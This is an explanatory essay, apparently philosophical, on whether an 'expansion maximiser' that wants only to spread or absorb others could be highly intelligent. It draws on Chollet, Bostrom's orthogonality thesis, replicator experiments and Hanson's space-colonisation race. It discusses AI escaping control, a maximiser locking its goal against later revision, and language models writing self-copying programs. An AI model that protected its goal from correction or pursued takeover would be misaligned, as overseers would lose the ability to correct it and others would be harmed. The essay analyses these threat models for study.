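A single success is even weaker evidence of intelligence. Legg and Hutter imagine a game in which a questioner points to twenty $10 notes, one at a time, and asks "Yes or no?" Players who answer "yes" get the note, so an intelligent player soon says "yes" every time. But in the thirteenth round, the questioner shoots anyone who says "yes". A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say "no" and survive. Similarly, a swarm might fill a galaxy only because it happened to miss the one planet that could have destroyed it.

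### Learning new skills

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) distinguishes intelligence from the skill it produces. A designer can make a machine very good at a known task by building in the answers or giving it unlimited practice, so Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks. His measure accounts for what the system knew at the start, how much it practiced, and how far the final test differs from the practice.

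Suppose three spreaders can each open 90% of the locks on a new kind of host. One started with the blueprints, one practised on 10,000 locks, and one practised on ten. They are equally skilled, but the one that needed only ten is the most intelligent, provided it didn't start with other useful knowledge.

To measure how far the test differs from the practice, let *A* be the shortest program that does as well as possible on the practice locks, and *B* the shortest program that opens enough of the new ones. The difficulty of generalising is

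(length of the shortest program that produces *B* from *A*) / (length of the shortest program that produces *B* from nothing)

If it takes 1,000 bits to specify *B* from scratch but only 200 bits given *A*, the difficulty is 200/1,000, or 0.2. If *A* already opens the new locks, the difficulty is zero, and the test doesn't measure the spreader's ability to adapt.

A machine with complete instructions for every host it would meet could spread everywhere without intelligence of this kind. It would need to learn only if it met something its designer had not foreseen.

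Unlike Legg and Hutter, Chollet thinks that we can measure intelligence only relative to a chosen range of tasks. Human intelligence seems general to us, but we are good at finding the shortest route through a set of points and so bad at finding the longest that a very simple rule beats us. An expansion maximiser might likewise be very good at anything that helped it spread and very bad at everything else. Chollet assumes that the system is trying to become skilled and doesn't try to explain why, so his measure doesn't assess the system's goal either.

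Chollet also observes that people rarely call evolution intelligent, although it fits many definitions of intelligence if we treat it as a single system. A population of viruses can evolve to evade a vaccine even though no individual virus learns anything. But it may need billions of failed copies, where a planner might need only a few attempts. If we count the failed copies as practice, the population adapts, but very inefficiently.

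Chollet does not claim that his definition of intelligence is the only correct one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a question-and-answer discussion of his proposal, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all people mean by the word.

### Understanding and consciousness

People may also use "intelligent" to mean that a being understands what it is doing. Dennett called abilities that do not depend on such understanding "competence without comprehension". Termites build mounds with elaborate shafts and chambers, but no termite has a plan of the mound. The architect of a cathedral, by contrast, can explain what each part is for. Dennett thought that understanding comes in degrees and is made up of simpler abilities, so it has no exact starting point.

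Two thought experiments suggest that even perfect performance would not prove understanding. John Searle (1980) imagined a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules for manipulating the characters, without knowing what any of them mean. Ned Block (1981) imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table. Legg and Hutter reply that they care only about how well a system works. If understanding improves performance, their measure of intelligence already includes its effects, and if it doesn't, it has no practical importance.

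A lookup table with a response to every defence would be as dangerous as a mind that understood those defences. That is enough for someone defending a planet, but it is less helpful to someone who wants to know whether the intelligence is genuine. An expanding agent could not rely on such a table for long, however. If it could observe any of ten things at each of 100 steps, the table would need about 10¹⁰⁰ entries, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A real machine would have to use general rules that covered many situations. Searle would say that following rules is still not understanding, while Dennett would say that understanding could only be a rich enough set of such abilities.

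The spreader might plan, learn and explain itself without feeling anything, so its intelligence wouldn't prove that it is conscious. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) describes theories on which consciousness provides particular mental abilities. It uses Chollet's separate definition of intelligence and examines how the two are connected. If consciousness helps a system learn, a spreader that has to learn might well be conscious.

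### Spreading against resistance

In a talk in San Francisco in July 2025, Joe Carlsmith described "locusts", which want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible, and said that they would need to be superintelligent and build spaceships. An audience member later doubted this. Carlsmith agreed that viruses kill people and that a blight or grey goo is possible, but said he was most worried about locusts with the full power of a superintelligence.

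The questioner then suggested that a superintelligence might start a blight in each galaxy it reached, since this could be the most efficient method. Carlsmith replied that this would depend on what the blight met there. If it had to fight intelligent beings or solve new problems, it would matter how quickly it could solve them and how many resources it used. He thought that a spreader would probably need to be intelligent eventually if there was enough competition, though a simple one might do well in the right surroundings.

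A calculation illustrates both points. Suppose each machine sends out four copies before it wears out, and hosts destroy 70% of them. On average 1.2 copies survive, so the population grows by 20% per generation without any thought. If the hosts then learn to destroy 80%, only 0.8 survive, and the population shrinks until it dies out unless a mutation or a plan protects more copies. Now suppose a planner uses so much energy on thinking that it can send out only two copies. Its population grows only if more than half of them survive. Where nothing resists, planners double each generation while the simple machines quadruple. Planners outgrow the simple machines only when their copies are more than twice as likely to survive.

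The questioner's superintelligence also shows that the intelligence may be in the designer rather than in the thing that spreads. Hintze found some evidence of this when he gave language models a description of his replication system and asked them to write a self-copying genome for it. Five of nine leading commercial models wrote one that worked and whose offspring also replicated. Two of seven medium-sized open models succeeded, and none of 18 smaller ones did. But the replicators the models wrote learned only how to repeat their own genomes.

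### Can a brilliant mind want only to spread?

If intelligence helps expanders overcome resistance, the most successful ones might be extremely intelligent. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis implies that such a mind could still want nothing but to spread. Knowing how to make more copies does not settle whether to want them. Bostrom allowed that some beliefs might motivate anyone who held them, but thought that an intelligent agent could still have a stronger desire that overrode this motivation.

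*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* quotes one of Bostrom's arguments for the orthogonality thesis: a member of an intelligent social species might resent free-riders or care about its reputation, but an artificial mind need not care about these things for their own sake. The essay finds this reasonable as a claim about what is possible, but objects that writers then treat the thesis as if it showed that hostile AI was likely. Similarly, a highly intelligent agent that wants only to expand may be possible without being likely.

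The thesis is also less plausible for very simple minds. A thermostat could not have the goal-sharing objective because it cannot represent "systems that have this same goal". Bostrom's claim allows for this exception because it covers only *almost* any combination of intelligence and goal.

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) examine an argument that AI threatens human existence because it may become superintelligent and escape control, and because any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal. They find that the claim about losing control requires general intelligence, whereas the claim about goals requires only instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to given ends. If "intelligence" changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion does not follow.

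A generally intelligent agent, in this sense, can step back from a task and ask whether it is worth doing. A chess player, for example, can notice that the building is on fire and abandon the game. If an expansion maximiser were clever enough to outwit every civilisation it met, it should presumably also be able to ask whether making more copies of itself was worth doing.

One reply is that the agent could outwit its hosts without questioning its goal. It would have to question its plans, its theory of physics and its beliefs about what the hosts know, but questioning the goal would not help it outwit them. Müller and Cannon could answer that a mind able to question everything else would need some peculiar block to stop it from questioning its goal.

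But the maximiser may not need a block on questioning its goal, because it could question the goal and still keep it. A chess player leaves a burning building mid-game because she wants to live more than she wants to win, but the maximiser has no other final goal that competes with spreading. It might explain very well why its hosts should be left alone and still absorb them, much as an atheist can explain a religious law without feeling bound by it.

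This reply fails if some reasons would move any sufficiently good reasoner, whatever it wanted. For example, the maximiser might realise that its hosts suffer when it absorbs them, and this alone might make it want to stop. Philosophers disagree about whether recognising a reason can create a new motive. If it can, there is a limit to how intelligent an expansion maximiser could become before it gave up its goal. Even if it can't, an assimilator could still lose its goal, because the minds it absorbed could supply the other goals that a pure maximiser lacks.

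### Does merging produce intelligence?

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, thinks merging is one of the main ways intelligence grows. In his book *What Is Intelligence?* (2025), he argues that life becomes more complex when replicators come to depend on one another and start to reproduce as a unit, as mitochondria and their host cells did. He thinks intelligence is largely prediction. Parts that cooperate have to predict one another, so larger partnerships can become more intelligent than their members.

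If he is right, an assimilator might become more intelligent as well as larger by absorbing others. Absorbing the nickel-mining robot would immediately give the assimilator new skills, but by Chollet's definition it would be more intelligent only if the combined mind also learned faster.

His best-known experiments on replicators are about how they arise. Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, filled a simulated "soup" with 131,072 random programs, each 64 characters long. In each round, or epoch, they joined random pairs of programs, ran each pair as one program, then split it and returned both halves to the soup. The programs could overwrite themselves and their partners. Nothing in the system rewarded copying, and almost none of the starting programs could copy themselves.

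To detect a takeover, the researchers measured how much of the soup's structure came from repeated patterns, using a file-compression program. Random characters hardly compress at all, but a soup full of copies compresses very well. They ran each version of the experiment 1,000 times:

| Version | Epochs | Runs with a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Random programs, with occasional mutations | 16,000 | About 40% |
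| The same without mutations, and with a fixed pattern of pairings | 16,000 | About 50% |
| Random programs, with occasional mutations | 128 | 0.3% |
| The same, plus one replicator written by hand | 128 | 22% |

A replicator present at the start has a fair chance of taking over within 128 epochs, as the last row shows for a handwritten one. Takeovers that early almost never happened without the handwritten replicator, so most replicators must have arisen after the start. Because replicators also arose without mutations, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that the main cause was the programs' changes to themselves and one another.

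Later stages could be more complex. In a version using the instructions of a real processor, the Z80, early replicators of different types coexisted in groups until others with a better copying method replaced them. In a version based on the language Forth, a single character could copy itself, and replicators that copied whole programs built on it. This is perhaps the closest the experiments come to showing small replicators combining into larger ones. But in SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, no replicators arose from random programs even after billions of runs. The shortest replicator the researchers could write in it was 60 characters, which may be too long to arise easily.

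A follow-up by Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), including Agüera y Arcas, casts doubt on how much the interactions contributed. It used a new test in *BFF* that detects individual replicators before they take over. The soup produced its first replicator after an average of about 5 million tested programs, compared with about 29 million when programs were generated completely at random. But random generation took only 450,000 when the researchers made half the characters working instructions. Small random mutations could also outperform the soup with a suitable mix of characters. The best mix included a character that the researchers had favoured because it made copying easier, so some of its success came from their knowledge.

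Knierim and colleagues also tested merging directly. They defined a merger as copying a run of characters that had not been copied together before, and cancelled any interaction that built too many mergers on top of one another. Replicators still appeared but no longer took over the soup, so merging helped replicators spread in this system but was not necessary to create them. The researchers still believe that biology makes powerful use of recombination, but they no longer consider these interactions a good model of it.

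Neither study tested whether the replicators were intelligent. A program that copies itself over whatever is next to it does one thing in one environment, like the grey goo in the first example. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues leave open how much complexity such systems can produce and whether anyone could guide them towards more complex functions. To test whether merging produces intelligence, researchers would need to give replicators unfamiliar problems other than copying, and see whether merged ones learned to solve them faster than unmerged ones of the same size.

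## How does it differ from a mind with several aims?

Unlike most minds with several aims, an expansion maximiser would not give up any expansion for the sake of something else. Since we can combine several aims into one or divide one into several, the number of aims matters less than whether the mind ever has enough of something, cares what others want, and can rethink its priorities.

### Why counting goals does not work

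Suppose a mind wants both to copy itself and to write songs, and values one song exactly as much as two copies. Its utility function is

*U* = copies + 2 × songs

Suppose a mind has two aims, and there is always a definite answer to how much of one it would give up for the other. We could say that it has two goals, or that its one goal is to maximise a function *U* that combines them, and both descriptions predict the same choices. Any number of aims can be combined in this way. We can also divide a single goal. A mind that wants as many copies of itself as possible wants copies in the northern half of the galaxy and copies in the southern half, and is willing to exchange one for the other.

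Some minds with several aims can't be described by one utility function. The woman who could not compare the Fabergé egg with her wedding album is one example. Another is a mind that wants more copies but refuses any risk of absorbing someone by force, however many copies it would gain. It prefers 101 copies without force to 100 without force, and it prefers either to 1,000 copies that required force once. According to von Neumann and Morgenstern's Continuity condition, some gamble between the 101 copies and the 1,000 should be better than a guaranteed 100. But every such gamble involves some risk of force, so this mind turns them all down. An absolute priority like this requires at least two aims to rank, and an expansion maximiser has only one. Many minds with several aims have no absolute priorities either.

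### When more is worth less

Suppose a mind has 100 units of energy to divide between expansion and music, and values the result at √*a* + √*b*, where *a* is the energy it uses for expansion and *b* the energy it uses for music. An even split gives √50 + √50, or about 14.1, while putting everything into one aim gives only √100, or 10. The even split is better because each extra unit put into an aim adds less value than the one before, so the first unit of music adds 1 while the hundredth unit of expansion adds only about 0.05.

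Other ways of valuing the same two things lead to different choices:

| Value of the result | Best amount for expansion | Best amount for music |
|---|---|---|
| √*a* + √*b* | 50 | 50 |
| 3√*a* + √*b* | 90 | 10 |
| 3*a* + *b* | 100 | 0 |
| *a* | 100 | 0 |

The mind in the second row cares three times as much about expansion as about music, but it still spends 10 units on music. The mind in the third row has the same two aims in the same proportion but spends nothing on music, because its hundredth unit of expansion is worth as much to it as its first. Here it makes the same choice as the expansion maximiser in the last row, so a second aim does not guarantee moderation.

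Diminishing returns would not make the maximiser moderate either. If it valued expansion at √*a* instead of *a*, it would still spend all 100 units on expansion, because it has no other use for them. It would only become more cautious about gambles. Suppose it could choose between a guaranteed 40 copies and a coin toss for 100 copies or none. A maximiser that valued copies linearly would take the toss, which yields 50 copies on average. One that valued them by their square root would take the 40, since √40 is about 6.3 and the toss has an expected value of 5.

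The way a mind divides its spending can also make it look as if it has several aims when it has only one. Suppose a maximiser needs both metal and fuel, and the number of copies it can make is the square root of the product of the two amounts. With 100 units to spend, an even split gives 50 copies, and spending everything on either one gives none. It would divide its budget just as evenly as the mind that loved music. But if it invented an engine that needed no fuel, it would stop buying fuel, because it only wanted fuel for making copies.

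A spreader might keep expanding even if its aim has a limit, as thirst does. Suppose it wants only that at least one copy survives, and each copy has an independent 90% chance of surviving. One copy gives it a 90% chance of success, two give 99%, and three give 99.9%. Every further copy would raise the chance slightly, so a spreader with no other aim would keep making them. If it also valued music, it would stop once another copy added less value than the music it could make with the same resources.

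### Caring what others want

A mind can also want others to get what they want. If such a mind met the nickel-mining robot, it would help the robot stockpile nickel, and if the robot switched to collecting ice, the mind would help with that. An expansion maximiser might help the robot too, but only while doing so helped the maximiser spread.

A mind with only one goal can still care about others. If its only final goal was for everyone else to achieve their ends, it would be as single-minded as an expansion maximiser but much better for others.

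Having several aims makes it easier to revise one of them. A woman who loves her work and her children, for example, may ask whether her ambition is good for the children. A formula that gives each aim a fixed weight leaves out this kind of revision, although we could add a rule for how the weights change with experience. An expansion maximiser can revise its methods just as freely, but it has no other aim by which to judge expansion.

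### Plato and Rawls on a single end

Korsgaard's example of the tyrannical soul comes from Book IX of Plato's *Republic*, where a man's one obsessive passion drives out any desire still restrained by shame. He spends his own money on it, then his parents', and then he steals. He has flatterers and victims but no friends, he is afraid of everyone, and he never has enough. Socrates calculates that a king's life is 729 times more pleasant than a tyrant's.

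Like the tyrant, a maximiser that valued each new copy as much as the last would never have enough. But the tyrant's life is bad partly because he misses friendship and security, which a pure maximiser would want only as a means to more copies.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls discussed people who subordinate everything to one "dominant end". He saw the appeal of having such an end, since it lets a person settle any choice by asking which option serves it best. His main example was Ignatius of Loyola, who thought people should prefer health to sickness, or wealth to poverty, only if it helped them to serve God. Rawls thought that living this way does not strictly violate the principles of rational choice, but strikes us as irrational or, more likely, mad. He added that the fanaticism is easier to see when the end is a definite one, such as wealth or political power.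 Expansion is at least as definite an end as these.

Rawls argued that a person has many different aims, and that serving only one of them disfigures the self. This gives people a good reason not to live like expansion maximisers, but it does not show that anything is wrong with the maximiser, which never had other final aims to sacrifice.

Elsewhere in the same book, Rawls imagined an intelligent man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass in parks and on lawns. Rawls suspected that something had gone wrong with the man, but accepted that if this really was his nature, counting grass was good *for him*. By the same reasoning, expanding could be good for an expansion maximiser. Its hosts would not have to tolerate its expansion, since Rawls also thought justice limits what anyone may do in pursuit of their own good.

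### Coherent eccentrics

The philosopher Sharon Street goes further in defending strange minds. In a 2009 paper she discussed "ideally coherent eccentrics", imaginary beings with bizarre values who make no mistakes of fact or logic. One is a version of the emperor Caligula who wants above all to make others suffer. Another is Derek Parfit's hedonist. He cares about pleasure and pain normally, except that he is indifferent to any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday, so he would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on a Monday.

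Many philosophers think such cases show that some things matter whatever anyone values. Street thinks that what a being has reason to do depends on its own values, so a coherent Caligula would have reason to torture people. Part of her reply, according to a comment on a post by exapologist (2013), is that we should set aside our linguistic intuitions. Saying that Caligula "has a reason" to torture someone may sound wrong only because we usually say this about behaviour we can sympathise with.

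Street also thinks these beings seem less obviously mistaken when we imagine them in detail. On one reading of Parfit's case, the hedonist's preferences change at midnight, and on Tuesday he bitterly regrets what he arranged. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) recounts Street's point that his earlier selves would then be at war with his Tuesday self, plotting to make him suffer. The post argues for a different reading, but if his preferences do change at midnight, he seems less like one man making a mistake than like several people with conflicting interests.

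An expansion maximiser with a stable goal would have no such conflict with its later selves. If Street is right and the maximiser is coherent and well informed, it makes no mistake when it absorbs its neighbours. This claim is stronger than the orthogonality thesis, which concerns only which minds are possible. The neighbours would also make no mistake by fighting back, because their reasons come from what they value. People who find it obvious that the maximiser has a reason to stop, whatever it wants, will take its case as evidence against Street.

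### Is an absorber bad at being an agent?

Michael Smith thinks an ideal agent would want not to interfere with others, which implies that an agent whose only goal is to absorb others is defective as an agent. He borrows from Judith Jarvis Thomson the idea that some kinds of thing have their own standard of success. A toaster that burns the bread is a bad toaster, for example, but there is no such standard for pebbles. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) adds that parasites can be better or worse at living off a host. An absorber might therefore be an excellent parasite, but that doesn't settle whether it could also be an excellent agent.

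According to Smith (2013), in *A constitutivist theory of reasons*, an ideal agent is as good as possible at knowing the world and at realising its desires in it. David Hume thought reason places no limit on what those desires are. Smith argues that some desires are part of being an ideal agent:

1. The two abilities can conflict. An agent might want to believe that it has filled the galaxy. To realise this desire it must believe so whatever the facts, but to know the world it must follow the evidence.
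2. A stronger desire not to interfere with its own ability to know the world would prevent this conflict. An ideal agent's mind is as coherent as possible, so it has this desire.
3. An agent that would damage its abilities tomorrow is no more ideal than one that would damage them today. The desire must therefore extend to its later abilities, including its ability to realise whatever it wants by then.
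4. The agent has no direct control over what its later self believes and wants, or over what other people believe and want. Smith sees no deep difference between the two cases, so the desire must extend to everyone whom the agent's actions can affect.

Ideal agents therefore want to help others have these abilities and not to interfere when they use them. These two desires override any others an ideal agent happens to have. Melting down the mining robot would destroy its abilities, and overwriting its goal would stop it getting what it wanted. The hosts would be free to resist, because the desire not to interfere does not protect desires that can be realised only by interfering with others.

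Smith's argument also counts against goal protection. He says an agent is less than ideal if it wants something to happen later even if it no longer wants it by then, and lays traps for its future self in case it changes its mind. A maximiser that locks its goal does something very similar.

In the 2024 version of the argument, Smith says an ideal agent should reliably succeed in doing what it has most reason to do, even if its circumstances change. An agent that doesn't care about others can succeed if their desires happen to fit with its own, if it never meets them, or if it is strong enough to dominate them. An absorber relies on dominating others, so it would fail if it met something stronger. Agents who all wanted to help one another and not interfere would not have this weakness.

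But this compares an absorber among possible enemies with an ideal agent among other ideal agents. For Smith, living among other ideal agents is part of being one. If a neighbour lost the desire not to interfere, he expects that it would still see a reason not to interfere and would restrain itself. An expansion maximiser would restrain itself only if it believed it had such a reason. An agent that cared about others could be just as fragile as the absorber if it lived next to a maximiser that lacked this belief.

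Some maximisers may have no reasons that could justify or condemn what they do. Smith thinks this is true of great white sharks, which are agents because they have desires and beliefs, but can't grasp the idea of being open to criticism. A maximiser without that idea would be a poor agent by his standard, but no more at fault than a shark.

### Bukoski's criticism

Bukoski (2016), in *A Critique of Smith's Constitutivism*, doubts that an ideal agent has to preserve its abilities. A good missile destroys itself to hit its target. An expansion maximiser that burned itself up to make a hundred copies would be like the missile. Lindeman, in *Functional Constitutivism's Misunderstood Resources*, replies that even a missile has to keep its guidance system working until it hits something. An agent's job, unlike the missile's, is never finished. Someone who wants to be a good neighbour, for example,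 always has more to do.

Unlimited expansion is never finished either, so this reply applies to the maximiser better than one might expect. But the maximiser could leave further expansion to its copies, and then it would need to preserve their abilities rather than its own.

Bukoski also rejected the step from one's future self to other people. My future self is me, or at least continuous with me, and other people are not. He argued that Smith either gives no reason to ignore this difference or assumes the moral impartiality he is trying to prove. Lindeman thinks Smith doesn't need the comparison, because agents depend on one another. I can't foresee whose help I might need some day, so I am best prepared if I want to help everyone and hinder nobody.

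An absorber that might one day need the robot's skills could take them now instead of relying on the robot's goodwill. Lindeman acknowledges in a note that people an agent helps may later use their abilities to hinder it, and that Smith needs to explain why helping them does not undermine the agent. Dependence gives an agent a reason to care what happens to others' abilities, but the agent might act on that reason by controlling them.

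Another objection relies on Bukoski's distinction between two kinds of ideal agent, one that is excellent by the standards of agency and one that is fully rational. In Smith's theory, our reasons depend on what we would want if we were fully rational. If the two kinds of agent want different things, a maximiser could be a bad example of an agent and still have no reason to change. Lindeman replies that full rationality also requires the desire to protect one's own judgement, because an agent without this desire could sabotage its judgement and would then be right about what is desirable only by luck. This is plausible for an agent's own judgement, but it extends to the robot's judgement only if the argument from dependence works.

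Lindeman defends only parts of Smith's theory and is not convinced that the whole theory succeeds. David Enoch, who invented the "shmagent", criticises it in *Constitutivism*. Lindeman quotes him asking why we should care about the function of agency at all.

### Why animals have many drives

Natural selection favours whatever leaves more copies, yet it has produced animals that want food, warmth, company and much else. Biologists measure reproductive success by *inclusive genetic fitness*, which roughly counts an animal's own offspring plus the extra offspring it helps its relatives to have. The psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides argued in the early 1990s that animals are "adaptation executers" rather than fitness maximisers, meaning that they carry out behaviour that helped their ancestors reproduce, often even when it no longer helps. For example, a taste for sugar was useful when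 ripe fruit was scarce, and people still have it now that sweets are plentiful.

In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky asks why evolution did not make people want inclusive genetic fitness itself. He notes that no one had an explicit concept of it before the twentieth century, and that people have no instinctive horror of condoms. A mind cannot pursue fitness as an explicit goal without some way to represent it.

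Even an early human who had the concept of fitness would have had trouble using it. Suppose she wanted only to have as many grandchildren as possible and needed to know which of ten fruits would help. Testing the fruits one at a time, with a 40-year wait to count the grandchildren after each, would take 400 years. A liking for sweetness gives her a rough answer in a second. Selection could also improve such drives gradually, whereas a general ability to plan for fitness would have been useless until most of its parts were in place.

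*Humans aren't fitness maximizers* uses a thought experiment to show how little people care about fitness for its own sake. Would you agree to die now if something made of your atoms would do everything it could to spread your genes? Most people would presumably be horrified by the offer. An expansion maximiser with a goal-sharing objective would accept a similar offer if its replacement had the same goal and could spread it better.

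People may still have been very good at spreading. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* argues that human intelligence enormously increased the success of human genes. If intelligent species often stopped reproducing because their desires had diverged from fitness, we might expect to find the ruins of dinosaur cities, and we don't. The evidence is thin because it comes mostly from one species that has had reliable contraception for only a few generations. But it suggests that a mind can spread very successfully without wanting to.

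Selection was unlikely to produce a planner with one explicit goal because it had to improve brains gradually, but that doesn't show such a planner is impossible. An engineer who already had the concept of a copy could write it directly into a machine's goal, and the machine could use existing knowledge of metal and fuel instead of waiting 40 years for results.

A planner with limited time might give itself something like drives. It could build a machine that sought fuel whenever its tank was low, without working out each time how fuel would lead to more copies. From outside, the machine might seem to have as many wants as an animal. But a planner that controlled its own design would remove the craving for fuel as soon as the craving stopped leading to more copies, whereas people still enjoy sweetness when they know a drink contains no sugar.

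## Would pure expansion win against other goals, and what would follow?

Pure expansion would beat other goals only if caring about something else slowed an entity down. An entity that wants to make music can often avoid the delay by expanding first and composing later. It is at a disadvantage mainly in a race where using up resources makes an entity faster but leaves nothing for later. Even the winner of such a race would eventually run out of things to absorb.

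### Copying the winner

Carlsmith presents his "locusts", which want only to grow and consume, as a problem for an assumption discussed in Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The assumption is roughly that agents with good values have no built-in disadvantage, because they can copy whatever strategy works for their competitors. For example, a utilitarian can gather resources in the same way as a competing paperclip maximiser. They differ only at the end, when one makes happy minds and the other makes paperclips.

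Suppose a locust and a music lover each start with 1 unit of resources, which grows by 10% per period if they reinvest everything. The locust does so. The music lover spends a little on music each period, so its resources grow by only 9%. After 100 periods the locust has (1.10/1.09)¹⁰⁰, or about 2.5, times as much as the music lover. After 500 periods it has about 96 times as much.

A more patient music lover could reinvest everything for 100 periods and start on the music afterwards:

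| | Resources after 100 periods | Already spent on music |
|---|---|---|
| Locust | 13,781 | 0 |
| Music lover who spends as it goes | 5,529 | 614 |
| Music lover who waits | 13,781 | 0 |

The patient music lover grows as fast as the locust. It also has more than twice as much to spend on music as the impatient one, even counting what the impatient one has already spent. But it will only spend this on music if its goal survives 100 periods of growth and copying.

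*Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) points out that growth like this cannot go on for long, because each new entity takes up space. If the Milky Way has 200 billion stars, an entity that started with one star and claimed 10% more each period would have them all after about 270 periods.

### When burning buys speed

Carlsmith is more worried about a case where waiting may not be enough. Suppose an entity arrives at a new galaxy and can burn all of it to reach the next one 1% faster. A locust would do this, but a paperclip maximiser would be reluctant because it wants the galaxy for paperclips.

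Suppose an entity that burns every star completely claims 11% more stars each period, while one that saves half of each star's resources claims 10% more. Both start with one star:

| Policy | Stars claimed after 100 periods | Stars with half their resources left |
|---|---|---|
| Always burn | 34,100 | 0 |
| Always save half | 13,800 | 13,800 |
| Burn for 90 periods, then save half | 31,100 | 19,100 |

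A music lover that always saves falls behind the locust by about 2.5 to 1. If it burns for the first 90 periods and then saves, it nearly keeps up. It also ends with more for music than if it had saved from the start, because it claims most of its stars in the last few periods.

This only works if the music lover knows roughly when the race will end. In an endless universe, there might never be a good time to stop burning resources. In ours, the expansion of space puts distant galaxies permanently out of reach, so the race ends once the last reachable galaxy is claimed.

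Burning more stars also adds less and less to a probe's speed, because nothing can travel faster than light. A probe needs about 3.5 times as much energy to travel at 99.9% of the speed of light as at 99%. On a journey of 100,000 light years, the extra energy would save about 900 years, which could still decide who arrived first.

Some expansion maximisers are not locusts. An entity with the resource objective counts the matter it controls, so it would burn a star only if this brought it more matter than it lost. An entity with the goal-sharing objective is held back by having to make sure that its successors share its goal. Carlsmith notes that agents who don't mind if their values drift can avoid this effort. If the checks cut growth from 10% to 9%, it would fall behind an entity with the copy objective, just as the impatient music lover fell behind the locust.

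### Racing for empty stars

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson modelled a race to colonise space in which colonists send "seeds" to distant stars, and each seed grows into a colony that sends out more seeds. Whoever lands first keeps the star. The colonists differ in what they value, and they are too spread out for anyone to control them all.

Let *R* be the resources a colony has for making seeds, *C* what each seed costs, and *A* the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive the trip. The expected number of surviving seeds per colony is

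*G* = *R*/(*CA*)

If *x* is the distance between one colony and the next, and *T* is the time from one landing to the next, the wave of colonists moves at speed *x*/*T*. The colonists at the front make *x*/*T* as large as possible while keeping *G* at 1 or more. If *G* were above 1, some of them could leave a little earlier, still replace themselves, and pull ahead of the rest.

For example, suppose each trip is 10 light years and takes 20 years, and one seed in 100 survives. A colony that grows for 80 years before launching can build 400 seeds, so four survive on average, and its line advances at a tenth of the speed of light. A colony that launches after 30 years can build only 100 seeds, so one survives on average, but its line advances twice as fast and reaches the empty stars first.

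Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. He does not estimate how much of a galaxy's resources expansion would use up, and it could be a small fraction.

Pure expansion might win at the frontier but not hold most of the territory. In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), Hanson explains that a colony could leave a few colonists behind to settle down, and that competition would select against this only weakly. Those colonists could fill the region after the frontier had moved on. Most of the colonised volume is eventually far behind the frontier, so most of it might belong to colonists who had stopped racing for the frontier. Hanson gave at least a 5% chance that his assumptions would apply well to at least 5% of our descendants in a million years.

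### Would the racers accept a truce?

Carlsmith treats Hanson's race as a problem that coordination could solve, since all the racers would prefer to go slower. Locusts would not agree to slow down, because they want to burn resources.

Suppose two music lovers each have 50 units of fuel and compete for an empty galaxy worth 100 units. Each gets a share in proportion to the fuel it burns. If each burns 25 units, neither can do better by changing how much it burns, because one more unit of fuel would win slightly less than one unit of galaxy. Each ends with 75 units, 25 of fuel and 50 of galaxy. If they had agreed to a truce and split the galaxy evenly, each would have kept all its fuel and ended with 100.

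If an entity that cares only about how much of the galaxy it claims takes the place of one music lover, it burns all 50 units of its fuel. The remaining music lover's best response is to burn about 21, which wins it 29 units of galaxy and leaves it with 29 units of fuel. The entity gets the other 71 units of galaxy.

That entity would refuse to split the galaxy equally. But it should accept 75 units without a race, and the music lover should be glad to offer them, because the music lover would then have 75 units instead of 58. An entity that wants territory can therefore accept a truce if each side can trust the other to keep it. A truce is impossible only with an entity that wants the burning for its own sake, as Carlsmith's locusts do.

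Hanson's racers might also become less willing to stop. He thinks selection would eventually leave colonists at the front who mainly valued whatever kept them there. Any agreement would have to come early, because once fast colonists with varied goals were far enough away, nobody behind them could reward or punish them effectively.

### Defence

A locust that wins the race to empty stars might still be unable to take occupied ones. Hanson assumes that even a moderately developed colony could defend itself with far fewer resources than an invader would need, since the invader must carry everything across interstellar space. In that case, a music lover could stop racing once it had enough stars and use most of their resources for music.

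Carlsmith is less confident that defence will be easier than attack. If it isn't, the music lover would have to keep building weapons for as long as locusts were nearby. One reader of his talk thought there was about an 80% chance that defence has the advantage, but conceded that large structures in space might be easy targets because they can't dodge.

Hanson adds that long-range weapons might destroy a colony even if no invader could capture it. An entity with the resource objective would gain nothing directly from destroying a star's resources, but it might still threaten to do so, or destroy a rival that was about to claim other stars.

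### Niches and alliances

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in a keynote in San Diego in December 2025 that fierce competition does not usually produce a single winner. Plankton compete intensely in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, yet there are a great many kinds. Millidge argues that species specialise because extra investment in any one ability tends to bring diminishing returns, and energy spent on one ability isn't available for another. Each species also creates opportunities for others, such as those that eat it.

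A species can also lose its advantage as it becomes common, because its competitors then gain more from adapting to beat it. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection. Suppose locusts grow by 12% per period when they are rare, but their growth rate falls by one percentage point for every 10% of the population they make up, because everyone else builds defences against them. If the others grow by 8%, the locusts' share of the population rises only until it reaches 40%.

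Competition can also favour cooperation. A locust with a strength of 3 could defeat any neighbour with a strength of 1, but five such neighbours together could defeat it. Millidge thinks values such as kindness and fairness evolved because they helped groups to cooperate and punish cheats. He expects something similar to happen among artificial minds if they have roughly equal power, can gain by trading, communicate well and remember how others have behaved. Cooperation would not restrain a locust stronger than all its neighbours combined.

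He also thinks cooperating minds might merge, and compares the result to the Borg. Minds that had a choice would join only if the merged mind offered them something they valued, so one that wanted only paperclips would attract few members. An assimilator that relied on consent would have the same problem, so it could grow very large, but probably not while keeping expansion as its only goal.

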